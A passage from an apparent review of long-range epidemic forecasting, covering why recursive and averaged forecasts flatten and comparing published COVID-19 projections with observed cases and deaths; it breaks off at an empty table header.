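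The same factor that keeps the forecast stable also shrinks the influence of the last real observation at each step. With J at 0.9, only about 4% of that influence remains after 30 steps. A recursive network that doesn't blow up can therefore flatten for the same reason as a stationary autoregression.

Projections also become less reliable when case counts leave the range of the training data. A network trained on at most 10,000 daily cases has no examples of what follows 30,000. Beyond the training range, some networks' predictions level off, while others continue in a straight line. Decision-tree models that average past outcomes cannot predict a count higher than any in their training data.

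*Dynamical errors in machine learning forecasts* (2025) tested recursive forecasts on the Lorenz system, a small set of chaotic equations. A small error grows about 2.7-fold in one Lyapunov time. Three common types of network kept their errors bounded for ten Lyapunov times, while another model broke down after about one. But one of these three networks stopped reproducing part of the system's motion after two Lyapunov times, and in more complicated test systems some networks drifted to the wrong range of behaviour. A projection can therefore stay within plausible limits and still be wrong about how the system moves.

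Evidence from disease data on recursive forecasting is mixed. *A Climate-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Generalizable Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) made recursive forecasts of RSV in 34 US states. Models without enough capacity to represent long-term patterns tended to smooth out sharp seasonal turns or react to them late. However, *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) found that its recursive model did better at every horizon than a version that predicted all horizons directly. The recursive model simulates many possible paths and feeds the random outcomes of each path back in as inputs, so it can preserve variation that a single best guess would remove.

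Error can also grow by a larger factor when a network predicts changes and adds them up than when it predicts levels directly. *Leaky-integrator reconstruction* (2026) compared six neural forecasters on 16 general datasets and found that the error after 336 steps was 14 times the one-step error when they predicted changes, and five times when they predicted levels. The one-step errors may differ, so these ratios do not show which forecasts were more accurate. The study also found that recursive forecasts can flatten because they damp themselves as their inputs become less varied.

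Forecasters can avoid recursion by training a separate model for each horizon or one model that outputs the whole sequence. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) took the median of 15 models that output 7, 14 or 28 days at a time. At 300 days, there is too little data to train either kind of model well. A 400-day series contains at most 100 pairs of dates that are 300 days apart, and these overlap so much that they provide very few independent examples. A network trained to minimise squared error also tends to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which may be flat even if every possible outcome is a wave.

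### How averaging hides waves

Suppose a forecaster is sure that a wave is coming but does not know when. Four simulated paths are equally likely, and each peaks at the same height but in a different month.

| Month | Path A | Path B | Path C | Path D | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 300 | 100 | 100 | 375 | 200 |
| 3 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 100 | 425 | 300 |
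| 4 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 425 | 300 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 375 | 200 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 150 | 100 |

Every path reaches 1,000, but the average never exceeds 425 and the median never exceeds 300. The median is still a reasonable forecast of cases in month 4, since it minimises the expected absolute error for that month, but it greatly underestimates how high the wave will get. Uncertain timing may be one reason the German forecasts in the winter of 2024–25 were too flat.

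*Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an imaginary island whose scientists know everything about a virus except when it will arrive. The scientists summarise their simulations day by day and prepare for a peak of 2,000 to 3,000 infections, although every simulated epidemic peaks above 4,000.

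The same effect appeared in 500 simulated curves of daily hospital admissions in Denmark from May to October 2020. In the scenario where people stopped social distancing, 67% of the curves peaked above the 75th percentile for that day, compared with 54% and 38% in two milder scenarios. A hospital manager who treated the middle half of the daily values as the likely range for the peak would have underestimated most of the peaks in two of the three scenarios.

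If only daily or weekly percentiles are collected, the peaks and totals of individual simulated paths can't be recovered later. Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, examined 5,920 simulated paths of COVID-19 in Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain, covering up to a year. From the paths, they could estimate the number, size and timing of peaks, and found that 10% of paths had a higher total than the preceding year. They could not meaningfully estimate the peaks or totals from weekly percentiles.

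The way forecasters combine models can also remove peaks from a projection. Sherratt and colleagues compared pooling all the models' projected paths with taking the median of the models' values at each percentile. The pooled ensemble included high autumn and winter incidence in Spain and several peaks in Belgium, but the median method's intervals did not. Pooling also gave much wider intervals, because it kept the models' disagreement about the shape of the epidemic.

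Averaging over places can hide waves in the same way. *Characterizing the Spatial Heterogeneity of the COVID-19 Pandemic through Shape Analysis* notes that a fall in one region can cancel a rise in another, so their average looks roughly constant. A flat national forecast may therefore be accurate but of little help to a region about to have a wave.

Juul and colleagues suggest summarising whole curves instead of each day separately. One method repeatedly draws a random group of curves and marks the area they span. Curves that often lie entirely inside that area count as more central, and the forecaster plots the range covered by the most central half. Forecasters can also count how many curves meet a condition that matters to hospitals. In the Danish simulations, fewer than 1% had at least 400 new patients a day for 40 consecutive days.

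### Checking whether the model's form produced the result

A good first test is to refit the model to data ending one, two and three months earlier and compare the results. If the logistic plateau is always slightly above the latest total, or the predicted end of the epidemic keeps moving later, the ending comes from the shape of the chosen curve, not from the data. Agreement between the refits is not always reassuring, because recent data have almost no effect on a model that gives the same year-ahead count from the top of a wave and from a lull.

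A projection can be extended without new data. A line that looks sensible at 300 days may fall below zero or exceed the population by day 1,000, and a neural forecast may repeat one value or one cycle indefinitely. Such behaviour shows where the projection was heading, though it doesn't prove that the earlier part is wrong.

When the central forecast is flat, plotting 20 or 30 individual paths can show why. If the paths peak on different dates, averaging has hidden the waves, and the distribution of peak heights is more informative than the central forecast. If each path only fluctuates around the same level, the model may be unable to produce a wave.

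The reader can also compare the projection with the model's long-run value, which is μ for the stationary autoregression, K for the logistic curve, zero infections for SIR and the value given by the formula above for SIRS. A neural network usually has no such formula, but the reader can run it from very different stretches of past data, such as a winter peak and a summer low. If the forecasts are nearly the same by day 300, the choice of starting data had little effect on the count predicted for that day.

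## How did projections of several hundred days compare with what happened?

Most of the long COVID-19 projections discussed here turned out badly wrong. Several gave a date for the end of an epidemic, and a larger wave came instead. Others predicted far too many cases, and a few were close. The shortest reached about three months ahead and the longest nearly 17. (Outcomes without a named source are official counts, rounded.)

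### Fifteen dates for the end of the epidemic

In *Forecasting the spread of COVID-19 using LSTM network*, Kumar, Sharma and colleagues (2021) gave dates by which 15 countries might contain the virus. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a series one step at a time and carries information forward from earlier steps. Their data ran from 15 February to 13 December 2020, and the predicted dates ranged from January 2021 to May 2022.

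Where daily cases were falling, the researchers had the network predict the next day's cumulative count from the current one, then fed each prediction back in until new cases reached zero. Where cases were rising, they first had the network extend the logarithm of daily cases, smoothed over seven days, until the curve peaked. They then treated those predictions as observations and continued with the first procedure. The method could therefore project one more peak and decline for a country, but no wave after that.

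They counted a country as having contained the virus when its daily new cases fell below 1% of the network's typical error for that country. They measured this error on the last 10% of the days, after training the network on the first 80% and tuning it on the next 10%. The threshold came to about 160 cases a day for India, 59 for the United Kingdom and 20 for Spain. This is an odd definition because a less accurate network raises the threshold, which makes containment easier to reach.

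India's predicted window ran from 29 March to 17 July 2021. Daily cases fell to about 11,000 in February, then rose to more than 400,000 at the start of May, about a month into the window. On 17 July India was still reporting about 40,000 a day. The United Kingdom's window ran from 26 March to 23 August. Daily cases fell to about 2,000 in early May, rose above 50,000 in July and were about 30,000 when the window ended.

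Kumar and colleagues had tested the method on New Zealand. With data up to 16 April 2020, the network predicted containment between 25 April and 15 May. They date New Zealand's first day without new cases to 13 May, inside that window, but elsewhere in the paper they give the date of containment as 21 May, six days after the window ended. Either way, the test is weak evidence for the 2021 dates, because it covered a period only 9 to 29 days ahead, in a country under strict lockdown where daily cases had already fallen to about 15. India's window ran from 106 to 216 days after the last data, and India was reporting nearly 30,000 cases a day when the forecast began.

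In another check, the network forecast 49 days ahead that India would have about 3,000 new cases a day at the end of January 2021, with a range from zero to 16,000. The actual number was about 12,000. A rival LSTM by Chandra, Jain and Chauhan had forecast 30,000 to 35,000, with a range of 22,500 to 40,000. Kumar and colleagues conclude that their network was more accurate. Its forecast was closer in number of cases, and its range contained the outcome. But the forecast was too low by a factor of four, while the rival's was too high by a factor of less than three. The factor is more informative for predicting when cases will reach zero, because it reflects how much too fast the predicted decline was.

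The paper appeared on 10 June 2021, about a month after India's second wave peaked. By then the windows for Australia, France, Iran, Italy and New Zealand had ended too.

### Iran, six months ahead

*Modeling and forecasting Spread of COVID-19 epidemic in Iran until Sep 22* (Abdollahi, Jalili Irani and Nouri-Moghaddam, 2021) projected cases, deaths and recoveries about 180 days ahead from 381 days of official data, up to 12 March 2021. Abdollahi and colleagues compared an LSTM with ARIMA, a simple autoregression and Facebook's Prophet, and preferred the LSTM because it had the lowest error on test data. They used cumulative counts because these are smoother, a practice that King and colleagues warn against.

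According to the abstract, deaths will reach zero in September 2021 if people take precautions seriously. In the discussion, a projection without this condition shows total deaths rising from 65,905 to more than 76,403 by 22 September "and beyond". The two projections are hard to reconcile, since a rising total means people are still dying.

Both were far too optimistic. Iran's worst wave so far came in August, when more than 700 people died on some days, and several hundred a day were still dying in September. The official death toll was about 118,000 on 22 September, so the projected total was 35% too low. But Iran had already recorded 61,142 of those deaths by mid-March. The projection implied about 15,000 more, and there were about 57,000, so its figure for new deaths was 73% too low.

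The paper's stated aim is to forecast with and without control measures, but its data consisted of dates and counts of cases, deaths and recoveries. With no data on masks, distancing or restrictions, the models could not estimate the effect of precautions. Abdollahi and colleagues appear to have added the condition in the abstract as their own interpretation of the curve.

An earlier LSTM forecast for Iran had also been too optimistic. According to *The role of the mass vaccination programme in combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, Wang and colleagues predicted that daily cases there would fall below 1,000 by mid-November 2020. The actual number was more than 10,000.

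### End dates from the first wave

In spring 2020, several forecasters used only a few weeks of data to calculate when the epidemic would end. In *Modeling and forecasting of the COVID-19 pandemic in India*, Sarkar and Khajanchi (2020) extended the SEIR model to six compartments, including people in quarantine and in isolation, and fitted it to India's daily cases up to 30 April. They projected that 95% of all the epidemic's cases would have occurred by 26 June and 99% by 27 July.

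India had about 1.4 million cases on 27 July. If that had been 99% of the final total, only about 14,000 more people would have tested positive. India reported almost 50,000 new cases that day, and its total reached 10.3 million by the end of the year.

The model had gone wrong much earlier. For 17 May, it predicted 70,948 cases without a further lockdown and 64,838 with one. India extended its lockdown and had more than 90,000. Sarkar and Khajanchi warned that new data would change the long-range prediction, and that cases might keep rising for months if people's behaviour stayed the same. But their abstract gives two precise dates with no range around them.

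A forecast for Canada came closer. Chimmula and Zhang trained an LSTM on data up to 31 March 2020 and predicted that the outbreak would end around June. Daily cases fell to a few hundred by the end of that month, and Musulin, Baressi Šegota and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence-Based Regression Methods in the Problem of COVID-19 Spread*, describe the forecast as accurate for the first wave. It got the decline roughly right, but calling it accurate is generous, because a few hundred cases a day is not the end of an outbreak. *Model-based forecasting for Canadian COVID-19 data* gives a total of 122,392 cases by 17 August and notes that the pandemic did not seem likely to end soon. By late December, Canada was reporting more than 6,000 cases a day.

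Some predictions of when the pandemic would end had hardly any calculation behind them. Ndiaye, Tendeng and Seck (2020), in *Analysis of the COVID-19 pandemic by SIR model and machine learning technics*, used data up to 2 April and expected most countries to overcome the pandemic by the end of that month. Their Prophet forecasts, which extended only five days, could not support that prediction, and neither could their SIR example, which used a hypothetical population of 10,000 in Senegal.

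The two long projections that differed most came from the same paper, *An epidemiological model for the spread of COVID-19* (Olivier and Craig, 2020), which fitted a seven-compartment model to South African data up to 8 May 2020. The first fit gave a projection of 24 million cases. Olivier and Craig considered this far too high, so they restricted the transmission rate to a value close to Italy's and refitted the model. The new projection was 570,000 cases and about 22,000 deaths (range 10,000 to 90,000), with infections peaking on 27 October.

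Both versions fit the data equally well, with the same mean squared error and an R² of 0.965 (1 would be a perfect fit), so Olivier and Craig had to use their own judgement to choose 570,000 over 24 million. They were right to reject the higher figure, but South Africa's first wave peaked in July and its case total passed 570,000 in mid-August. Late October was a lull between waves. Official deaths passed 22,000 in December 2020 and 90,000 about a year later.

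Olivier and Craig also tested the model on Germany, whose first wave was nearly over. Fitted only to German data up to 28 March, the model had an even better R² of 0.994, but it predicted more than a million cases by mid-May and a peak at the end of June. Germany had about 175,000 cases by mid-May, and infections had peaked in April. This was good evidence that a close fit to early data does not make a long projection reliable. Restricting the transmission rate made the South African projection more plausible, but the model could not predict when restrictions would end.

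### Deaths in the United States, Brazil and the United Kingdom

The most influential American projections in spring 2020 came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, and White House officials cited them at briefings. IHME's first model fitted a bell-shaped curve to deaths, so projected deaths had to fall about as quickly as they rose. In late March it projected about 81,000 US deaths over the next four months, with an interval from 38,000 to 162,000, and fewer than ten deaths a day by early June. In April, IHME lowered the central projection to about 60,000 deaths by early August.

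US deaths passed 60,000 before the end of April and reached about 150,000 by late July. In early June, many hundreds of people were still dying every day. The first projection's interval contained the July total near its upper end, so a hospital planner who prepared for the upper limit would have done much better than one who used the central figure. The revised projection used more data, but its central figure was less accurate because the data came from the weeks when deaths were levelling off. IHME added a compartment model in May.

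Doornik and colleagues plotted later projections of deaths against the outcomes. IHME's projections covered Brazil and the United Kingdom more than three months ahead, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's covered Brazil six weeks ahead. The outcomes again deviated hugely from the long projections, so Doornik and colleagues distrust the published intervals. They attribute the deviations to events that nobody had anticipated, which few methods of calculating intervals allow for.

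Their comparison uses graphs and gives no measure of error, so it does not show how large the typical error was. Some of IHME's projections were also scenarios that assumed universal mask use, a rapid vaccine rollout or relaxed restrictions, so not all of the gap between the projections and what happened is forecast error.

Brazil's official figures show some of the changes a long forecast would have had to anticipate. *Estimating time-varying epidemiological parameters and underreporting of Covid-19 cases in Brazil* (Lima, Tupinambás and Guimarães, 2024) lists 194,949 reported deaths in 2020 and 424,107 in 2021, when deaths peaked at more than 3,000 a day. Reported cases peaked highest in 2022, but deaths fell to 74,797 that year as vaccination spread and the milder Omicron variant took over. A model fitted to the relationship between cases and deaths in 2020 would have been wrong about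 2021 and 2022 in different ways.

### Projections and outcomes compared

In *The evaluation of COVID-19 prediction precision with a Lyapunov-like exponent* (2021), Jiří Mazurek compared 28 published forecasts of total cases with the outcomes. Four of them, by Bedi and colleagues, used a compartment model to look 113 days ahead, from 9 September to 31 December 2020. The table includes these four as he lists them.

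| Projection | Last data or start | Method | Horizon | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHME, US | Late March 2020 | Bell-shaped curve | 4 months | 81,000 deaths | About 150,000 |
| Chimmula and Zhang, Canada | 31 March 2020 | LSTM | About 3 months | End around June | A few hundred cases a day, then larger waves |
| Sarkar and Khajanchi, India | 30 April 2020 | Compartment model | 88 days | 99% of all cases by 27 July | About 14% of the cases reported in 2020 alone |
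| Olivier and Craig, South Africa | 8 May 2020 | Compartment model | 172 days | Peak on 27 October | Peak in July |
| Bedi and colleagues, US | 9 September 2020 | Compartment model | 113 days | 12.3 million cases | 20.3 million |
| Bedi and colleagues, India | 9 September 2020 | Compartment model | 113 days | 34.0 million cases | 10.3 million |
| Bedi and colleagues, Brazil | 9 September 2020 | Compartment model | 113 days | 6.9 million cases | 7.6 million |
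| Bedi and colleagues, Russia | 9 September 2020 | Compartment model | 113 days | 1.6 million cases | 3.2 million |
| Kumar and colleagues, India | 13 December 2020 | LSTM | 106–216 days | Containment | Over 400,000 cases a day in May |
| Kumar and colleagues, UK | 13 December 2020 | LSTM | 103–253 days | Containment | Over 50,000 cases a day in July |
| Kumar and colleagues, Brazil | 13 December 2020 | LSTM | 155–241 days | Containment | Tens of thousands of cases a day |
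| Kumar and colleagues, Japan | 13 December 2020 | LSTM | 225–363 days | Containment | About 25,000 cases a day in August, 100 in late November |
| Kumar and colleagues, US | 13 December 2020 | LSTM | 372–514 days | Containment | About 800,000 cases a day in January 2022 |
| Abdollahi and colleagues, Iran | 12 March 2021 | LSTM | 194 days | 76,403 total deaths | About 118,000 |

Japan comes closest to a success among the five LSTM rows for 2021. Its cases became very rare before the window ended on 11 December, although they stayed above the threshold of nine a day. But they first rose to about 25,000 a day in August, inside the same window. The forecast procedure could not produce a peak that late followed by such a fast decline, so the match in November looks like luck.

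Bedi and colleagues forecast too few cases for three countries and too many for India. India's epidemic peaked about a week after the forecast began, while the American and Russian epidemics grew much larger in the autumn. The forecast of Brazil's total was only 9% too low, but that total included the roughly 4.2 million cases Brazil already had on 9 September. For cases after that date, the forecasts were about 20% too low for Brazil, 58% too low for the United States, 75% too low for Russia and about five times too high for India. Brazil's 20% error is still a good result for a forecast of nearly four months.

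Mazurek scores the forecasts with a "divergence exponent", which for a forecast t days ahead is

λ = |ln(predicted total / observed total)| / t

For India this is ln(34.0/10.3)/113, or 0.0106, which means that the ratio of the predicted total to the actual one grew by about 1% a day. Unlike MAPE, the measure treats overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally. But dividing by t makes long forecasts look better than they were. A ten-day neural-network forecast for the United States that was 34% too high scores 0.029, almost three times as bad as the Indian forecast, which was 231% too high. Someone planning for 31 December needs to know the total error on that date, however many days it took to build up.

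The collection also contains a likely mistake. One of its two best-scoring forecasts was for 3.8 million cases in India on 30 June 2020, against a listed outcome of 3.68 million. The same table lists 190,648 cases in India on 31 May, so the total would have had to grow 19-fold in a month. India reached 3.68 million around the end of August. Either the date is wrong or the forecast was about six times too high.

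Another forecast in the collection predicted 5.75 million cases worldwide by 22 May 2020, 82 days ahead. The observed count was 5.52 million, within 4% of the forecast. The world had fewer than 100,000 recorded cases when the forecast began on 1 March, so cases already counted do not explain its accuracy. However, errors for individual countries can cancel out in a world total, and one success among 28 forecasts may be partly due to chance.

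A forecast can also be close on deaths but far off on cases. *Deep learning via LSTM models for COVID-19 infection forecasting in India* describes a forecast by Velásquez and Lara that the US epidemic would peak around 14 July 2020, with 132,074 deaths and 1,157,796 infected people. By then the country had recorded more than 139,000 deaths, slightly above the forecast, but more than 3.5 million cases. Wider testing may explain part of the difference, because it raised the number of recorded cases for each death.

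A tenfold gap between a projection and the official count may come from different estimates of past deaths rather than from a forecasting error. *Rapid review of COVID-19 epidemic estimation studies for Iran* lists a model by Ghaffarzadegan that, in one scenario, put cumulative deaths at 95,658 by 20 June 2020, when the official number was 9,507. But the model's figure for 19 March was already 15,317, compared with 1,284 official deaths. The gap was therefore present from the start, and it reflects a belief that Iran was missing most of its deaths. The model projected growth fairly well, with deaths rising 6.2-fold from March to June, compared with 7.4-fold in the official count.

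### Can "if nothing changes" be tested?

Forecasters often defend long projections by saying that they assumed unchanged conditions. Kumar and colleagues say that their predicted dates are based on the existing situation and that the network needs retraining if restrictions change. Doornik and colleagues make a related point about their short forecasts, which they hope governments will act on and so make wrong. The forecasts could then still serve as estimates of what would have happened otherwise.

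The defence has some merit, because forecasts can change what they predict. But nobody can check a conditional forecast unless the forecaster specifies the conditions. Kumar and colleagues did not define the existing situation, and Abdollahi and colleagues did not define taking precautions seriously. Restrictions changed repeatedly in most countries during 2021, so if the defence is taken literally, almost no outcome could count against the predicted dates.

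The dates would then be of little use to the policymakers, business partners and entrepreneurs to whom Kumar and colleagues recommend their results. A shop owner deciding whether to sign a lease, for example, needs to know how many people will be ill next summer under whatever conditions exist then.

Kumar and colleagues also apply the defence unevenly. With data up to 25 April 2020, their network predicted that Australia would contain the virus between 1 June and 5 July. Australia did not, but they still call their model more reliable than a rival SIR model that had predicted 23 May, because Australia might have succeeded by 5 July if it had not lifted restrictions. They call the Canadian forecast "somewhat close" because cases fell before the second wave. Yet they count the New Zealand forecast as a success, although New Zealand also eased its lockdown at the end of April, during the predicted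 window. Excusing misses when restrictions change, but counting hits regardless, makes the forecasts look more reliable than they were.

The first weeks of a projection still allow a partial test, because conditions change less in that time than over the whole period. The network's forecast for India was already too low by a factor of four after 49 days, while cases were still falling and well before the second wave. Relaxed restrictions can't explain much of that error. In the United Kingdom, the Alpha variant was already spreading on 13 December 2020, so it was an existing condition, although it was not visible in the case counts. Daily cases then roughly tripled in four weeks while the government tightened restrictions.

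Some later changes should have made the forecasts more likely to come true. Vaccination had barely begun in December 2020, but by summer 2021 most British adults had received two doses. If conditions had stayed the same, with no vaccines, containment would presumably have been harder to reach.

To make such a projection testable, the forecaster could state in advance the assumed levels of contact, vaccination and each variant. Others could then check whether the assumptions held, or rerun the model with the actual values. This would not work for a network whose only input is past cases, because it cannot take these levels as inputs.

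### How often do long projections fail?

The projections in the table are not a representative sample, so they can't give a reliable failure rate. Critics tend to pick out spectacular failures, and modellers tend to cite their successes. Mazurek chose forecasts for the variety of their methods and says general conclusions would require far more data.

*On the reliability of predictions on Covid-19 dynamics* (Gnanvi, Salako and colleagues, 2021), a systematic review, searched for every forecast that met fixed criteria and compared published predictions from 2020 with the observed numbers of cases and deaths. The 95% intervals for cumulative cases contained the outcome 75% of the time, so they missed about five times as often as they should have. But the review appeared in January 2021, about a year after the pandemic began, so very few projections of several hundred days could have reached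 their target dates by then.

In *Computational models predicting the early development of the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden* (2022), Gerlee, Jöud and colleagues narrowed 1,672 articles and reports to 12 studies that passed a quality check, and added four reports by Sweden's public health agency. They could calculate a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) in 12 comparisons.

| Outcome | MAPE of each model |
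|---|---|
| Patients in intensive care, Stockholm | 14%, 22%, 224%, 277%, 346%, 868%, 931% |
| Cumulative deaths, Sweden | 18%, 23%, 43%, 49%, 390% |

Eight of the 12 studies had errors above 30%, which Gerlee and colleagues rate as poor. Their abstract reports four studies with errors below 20%, but their results show only two below 20% and two between 20% and 30%.

The best intensive-care forecast used data up to the end of May 2020, after the peak, and the second best used data up to the peak. All four models calibrated or published before the peak had errors above 200%. The worst forecast of deaths covered only a week, so long horizons did not explain all the large errors.

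Eight out of 12 can't be taken as a general failure rate for long forecasts, because the review covers one country and mostly one wave, and some studies appear in two versions. Many of the models also produced scenarios that were presented as predictions. One study was meant to create scenarios but used "predict" or "prediction" 16 times. Gerlee and colleagues think this confusion helps to explain the poor results.

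A forecaster can avoid the selection problem by covering every place at once and reporting all the results. Kriston (2020) did this for 251 countries and regions in *Predictive accuracy of a hierarchical logistic model of cumulative SARS-CoV-2 case growth*, with forecasts from the end of March 2020. Accuracy was very high in nearly all regions after two weeks, high in most after one month and "notable" in the majority after two months. However, these were cumulative counts, which make errors look smaller, and two months is far short of several hundred days.

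None of these reviews gives a failure rate for projections of several hundred days. Calculating one would require a set of long projections that were registered before their outcomes were known and scored on new cases or deaths at the same horizons. The forecast hubs registered and scored forecasts this way, but mostly for horizons of up to four weeks.

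## Which forecasts three to twelve months ahead came close, and why?

Some forecasts of COVID-19 deaths were fairly accurate up to three months ahead, and one set stayed fairly accurate for six months over a single winter. The evidence for forecasts a year ahead is much weaker. Most of the best results come from retrospective forecasts. These can benefit from hindsight even if the model uses no data from after the date the forecast starts from, because researchers already know how the epidemic went when they decide what to put in the model.

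### Deaths up to 12 weeks ahead

The broadest evidence comes from forecasts that modellers published in real time. Friedman, Liu and colleagues reviewed 386 models in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (2021). Only seven predicted deaths at least four weeks ahead in at least five countries and had a dated public archive of past forecasts.

For forecasts released in October 2020, the median error in total deaths rose from 1.0% at one week to 26.9% at 12 weeks. At six weeks, every model's median error was below 15%. In an earlier version of the study, Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2020) found a similar increase for forecasts released in July, from 1.8% to 24.6%. (Both versions call this measure MAPE, but it is a median, so a few huge misses barely affect it.)

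These errors look small because they are percentages of cumulative deaths. Friedman and colleagues shifted each forecast to match the recorded total on its release date, so all of the error came from deaths after that date. If a country's total grew by half over the 12 weeks, a 26.9% error in the total would be an 81% error in new deaths. If the total doubled, the error in new deaths would be 54%.

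The models were less useful for predicting when deaths would peak. The median error was eight days when the peak was a week away and 29 days when it was eight weeks away, and the predicted peaks tended to be too early. Friedman and colleagues counted only forecasts made after deaths had begun to rise, so the results don't show whether the models could predict a wave before it started.

Seasonality explains part of the difference between models. In autumn 2020, models that ignored it tended to predict flat or falling deaths for the northern winter, while those that included it predicted large increases, and deaths did surge. The October forecasts had their largest six-week errors in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, at 29.8%. The researchers who compared the models belonged to IHME, whose own model had the second-lowest error at 12 weeks, but they made their data and code public.

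*Accurate long-range forecasting of COVID-19 mortality in the USA* (Ramazi, Haratian and colleagues, 2021) reported a much smaller error. Its method predicted weekly US deaths ten weeks ahead with an average error (MAPE) of 9%, compared with 28% for the best model on the US hub. The error was calculated on new deaths each week, so including earlier, already known deaths did not lower it. But the hub's teams had submitted their forecasts in real time, while Ramazi and colleagues tested theirs afterwards, on only six target weeks in autumn 2020.

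The method finds past weeks that resembled the latest one in deaths, cases, testing, weather and people's movements, then averages the deaths that followed them. It builds a separate model for each horizon and target week. This direct approach had a mean absolute percentage error at least 10.5 percentage points lower than that of a recursive forecast.

The 9% error is probably not typical of the method. The MAPE was about 15% at five weeks, 17% at nine weeks and 9% at ten. The tenth week should not be so much easier to predict than the ninth, so the low figure is probably luck. Ramazi and colleagues also compared their design with the alternatives on the same few weeks, so it is hard to tell whether their design was better or just happened to suit that autumn.

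The method also cannot predict more deaths than the highest count in its past data, because it averages past counts. In January 2021 COVID-19 was killing more than 20,000 Americans a week, more than in any week of the spring 2020 wave. No ten-week forecast from this method could have reached that level. The data began in March 2020, so there were fewer than 20 past examples to choose from for a ten-week forecast, and the published settings average at least ten of them.

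### When people react to the epidemic

Friedman and colleagues suggest that many compartment models overestimated deaths because they left out how people and governments react to a worsening epidemic. Modelers often include this reaction by making transmission fall as recent deaths rise, according to *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, tested how much this improves forecasts.

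One study began with 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths from 61 models, submitted to the US hub between April 2020 and March 2021. Ensembles and models that did not describe transmission, such as curve fits and machine learning, were better than ordinary compartment models up to four or five weeks ahead, but worse beyond that.

Compartment models with "state resetting" were the most accurate group on average, at both short and long horizons. A model that runs from the start of the epidemic gradually diverges from the data, so it may have the wrong number of infected people when the forecast begins. Resetting replaces that number with one that fits recent deaths. Only 9% of the models did this, so the result may partly reflect the skill of a few teams.

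Rahmandad and colleagues then built a simple model, SEIRb, which adds behaviour to the SEIR model. Its transmission rate is

β = β₀ × w / (1 + a × D)^c

β₀ is the transmission rate when people perceive no risk, and w is the effect of the weather. D is the perceived risk, which follows recent deaths per person with a delay. The delay can be shorter when deaths are rising than when they are falling, since people may become careful faster than they relax. The researchers estimated a and c, which determine how strongly people react, separately for each US state.

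Suppose each infected person would infect 2.5 others if nobody were careful, c is 1, and a is 0.5, with D measured in daily deaths per million people. Ignoring immunity, the model gives these results.

| Perceived daily deaths per million | Effective reproduction number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.6 |

Infections fall when people perceive more than three daily deaths per million and rise when they perceive fewer, so daily deaths fluctuate around that level. A forecaster who knows how strongly people react can predict that level many weeks ahead, even if the current growth rate is uncertain. This reaction also keeps the reproduction number near 1, so counts change little, which helps explain why a forecast of no change is hard to improve on.

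If winter weather raises w by 20%, the level rises from three to four deaths per million, and a forecaster can anticipate that rise. If a new variant raises β₀ by half, the level rises to 5.5, but a forecaster who doesn't know about the variant will still predict three.

Rahmandad and colleagues tested SEIRb retrospectively in 53 US states and territories, forecasting from 46 dates between May 2020 and March 2021 and fitting it only to data from before each date. Its errors were smaller than those of a median ensemble that included the hub's models, and beyond five weeks it ranked second among the individual models. It also beat a forecast of no change at every horizon up to 20 weeks, although the best models' advantage over that forecast stopped growing after 12 weeks.

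Behaviour mattered most to the model's accuracy. Without it, the model did worse than the ensemble and most of the individual models. Resetting improved forecasts up to about eight weeks ahead, while the weather effect was more useful at longer horizons.

Real-time forecasts also give some support for including behaviour in models. IHME's model was among the most accurate on the hub at long horizons, and its main scenario imposed restrictions whenever projected deaths passed eight per million per day. Rahmandad and colleagues could not confirm that any other model on the hub simulated this kind of reaction.

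The SEIRb results are less certain than one might expect from 46,116 comparisons. Epidemics in different states rose and fell together, so a model that got the autumn 2020 peak right would score well in many states at once. The test ended in May 2021, before the Delta wave, and the model leaves out vaccination and variants. Rahmandad and colleagues acknowledge that they built the model after the fact and probably benefited from hindsight. They knew that the epidemic had come in repeated waves, which a forecaster in May 2020 could not have been sure of. They also scored only point forecasts of deaths, so the test did not measure the accuracy of prediction intervals or case forecasts.

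### Six months ahead in ten US states

In *Development of Accurate Long-lead COVID-19 Forecast*, Yang and Shaman (2023) predicted weekly cases and deaths up to 26 weeks ahead. They simulated 500 paths of a compartment model for each forecast and tried three ways to improve the forecasts.

Their "deflation" method pulls the paths closer together. At each step of the forecast, it changes each path's numbers of susceptible, exposed and infectious people to

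new value = average + 0.9 × (old value − average)

If the paths average 2 million susceptible people and one path has 2.5 million, deflation reduces that path's number to 2.45 million. Without this correction, some paths have a large outbreak too early, which leaves them too few susceptible people for a wave later, when the real one may come.

Deflation, which limits how quickly the simulated paths spread apart, raised the probability that the forecasts gave to the actual outcomes by 34% to 43% for cases and 13% to 17% for deaths. It adds no information about the future, however, and can make forecasts overconfident. Some deflated forecasts gave zero probability to the week when the peak occurred, so Yang and Shaman did not try stronger deflation.

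They also allowed for new variants without predicting any particular one. They treated variants as more likely to appear after a large local wave, or at times of year when much of the world was having one. At those times they slightly increased the assumed transmissibility of the virus and the assumed number of susceptible people. This improved case forecasts during the Alpha, Delta and Omicron waves but made little difference in the wave before them.

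The forecasts accounted for seasonality using an estimate of how temperature and humidity affect transmission, which started from a model of influenza. This improved forecasts in the colder half of the year but made them worse in the warmer months of 2021 and 2022, when new variants caused summer waves.

Yang and Shaman evaluated the combined method more than 25,000 times on retrospective forecasts made between July 2020 and September 2022. The method gave the actual outcomes a 64% higher probability for cases and a 38% higher probability for deaths than the same model without the three changes. The table shows how many point forecasts came within 25% of the actual count.

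| Period predicted | Cases, original model | Cases, improved model | Deaths, original model | Deaths, improved model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
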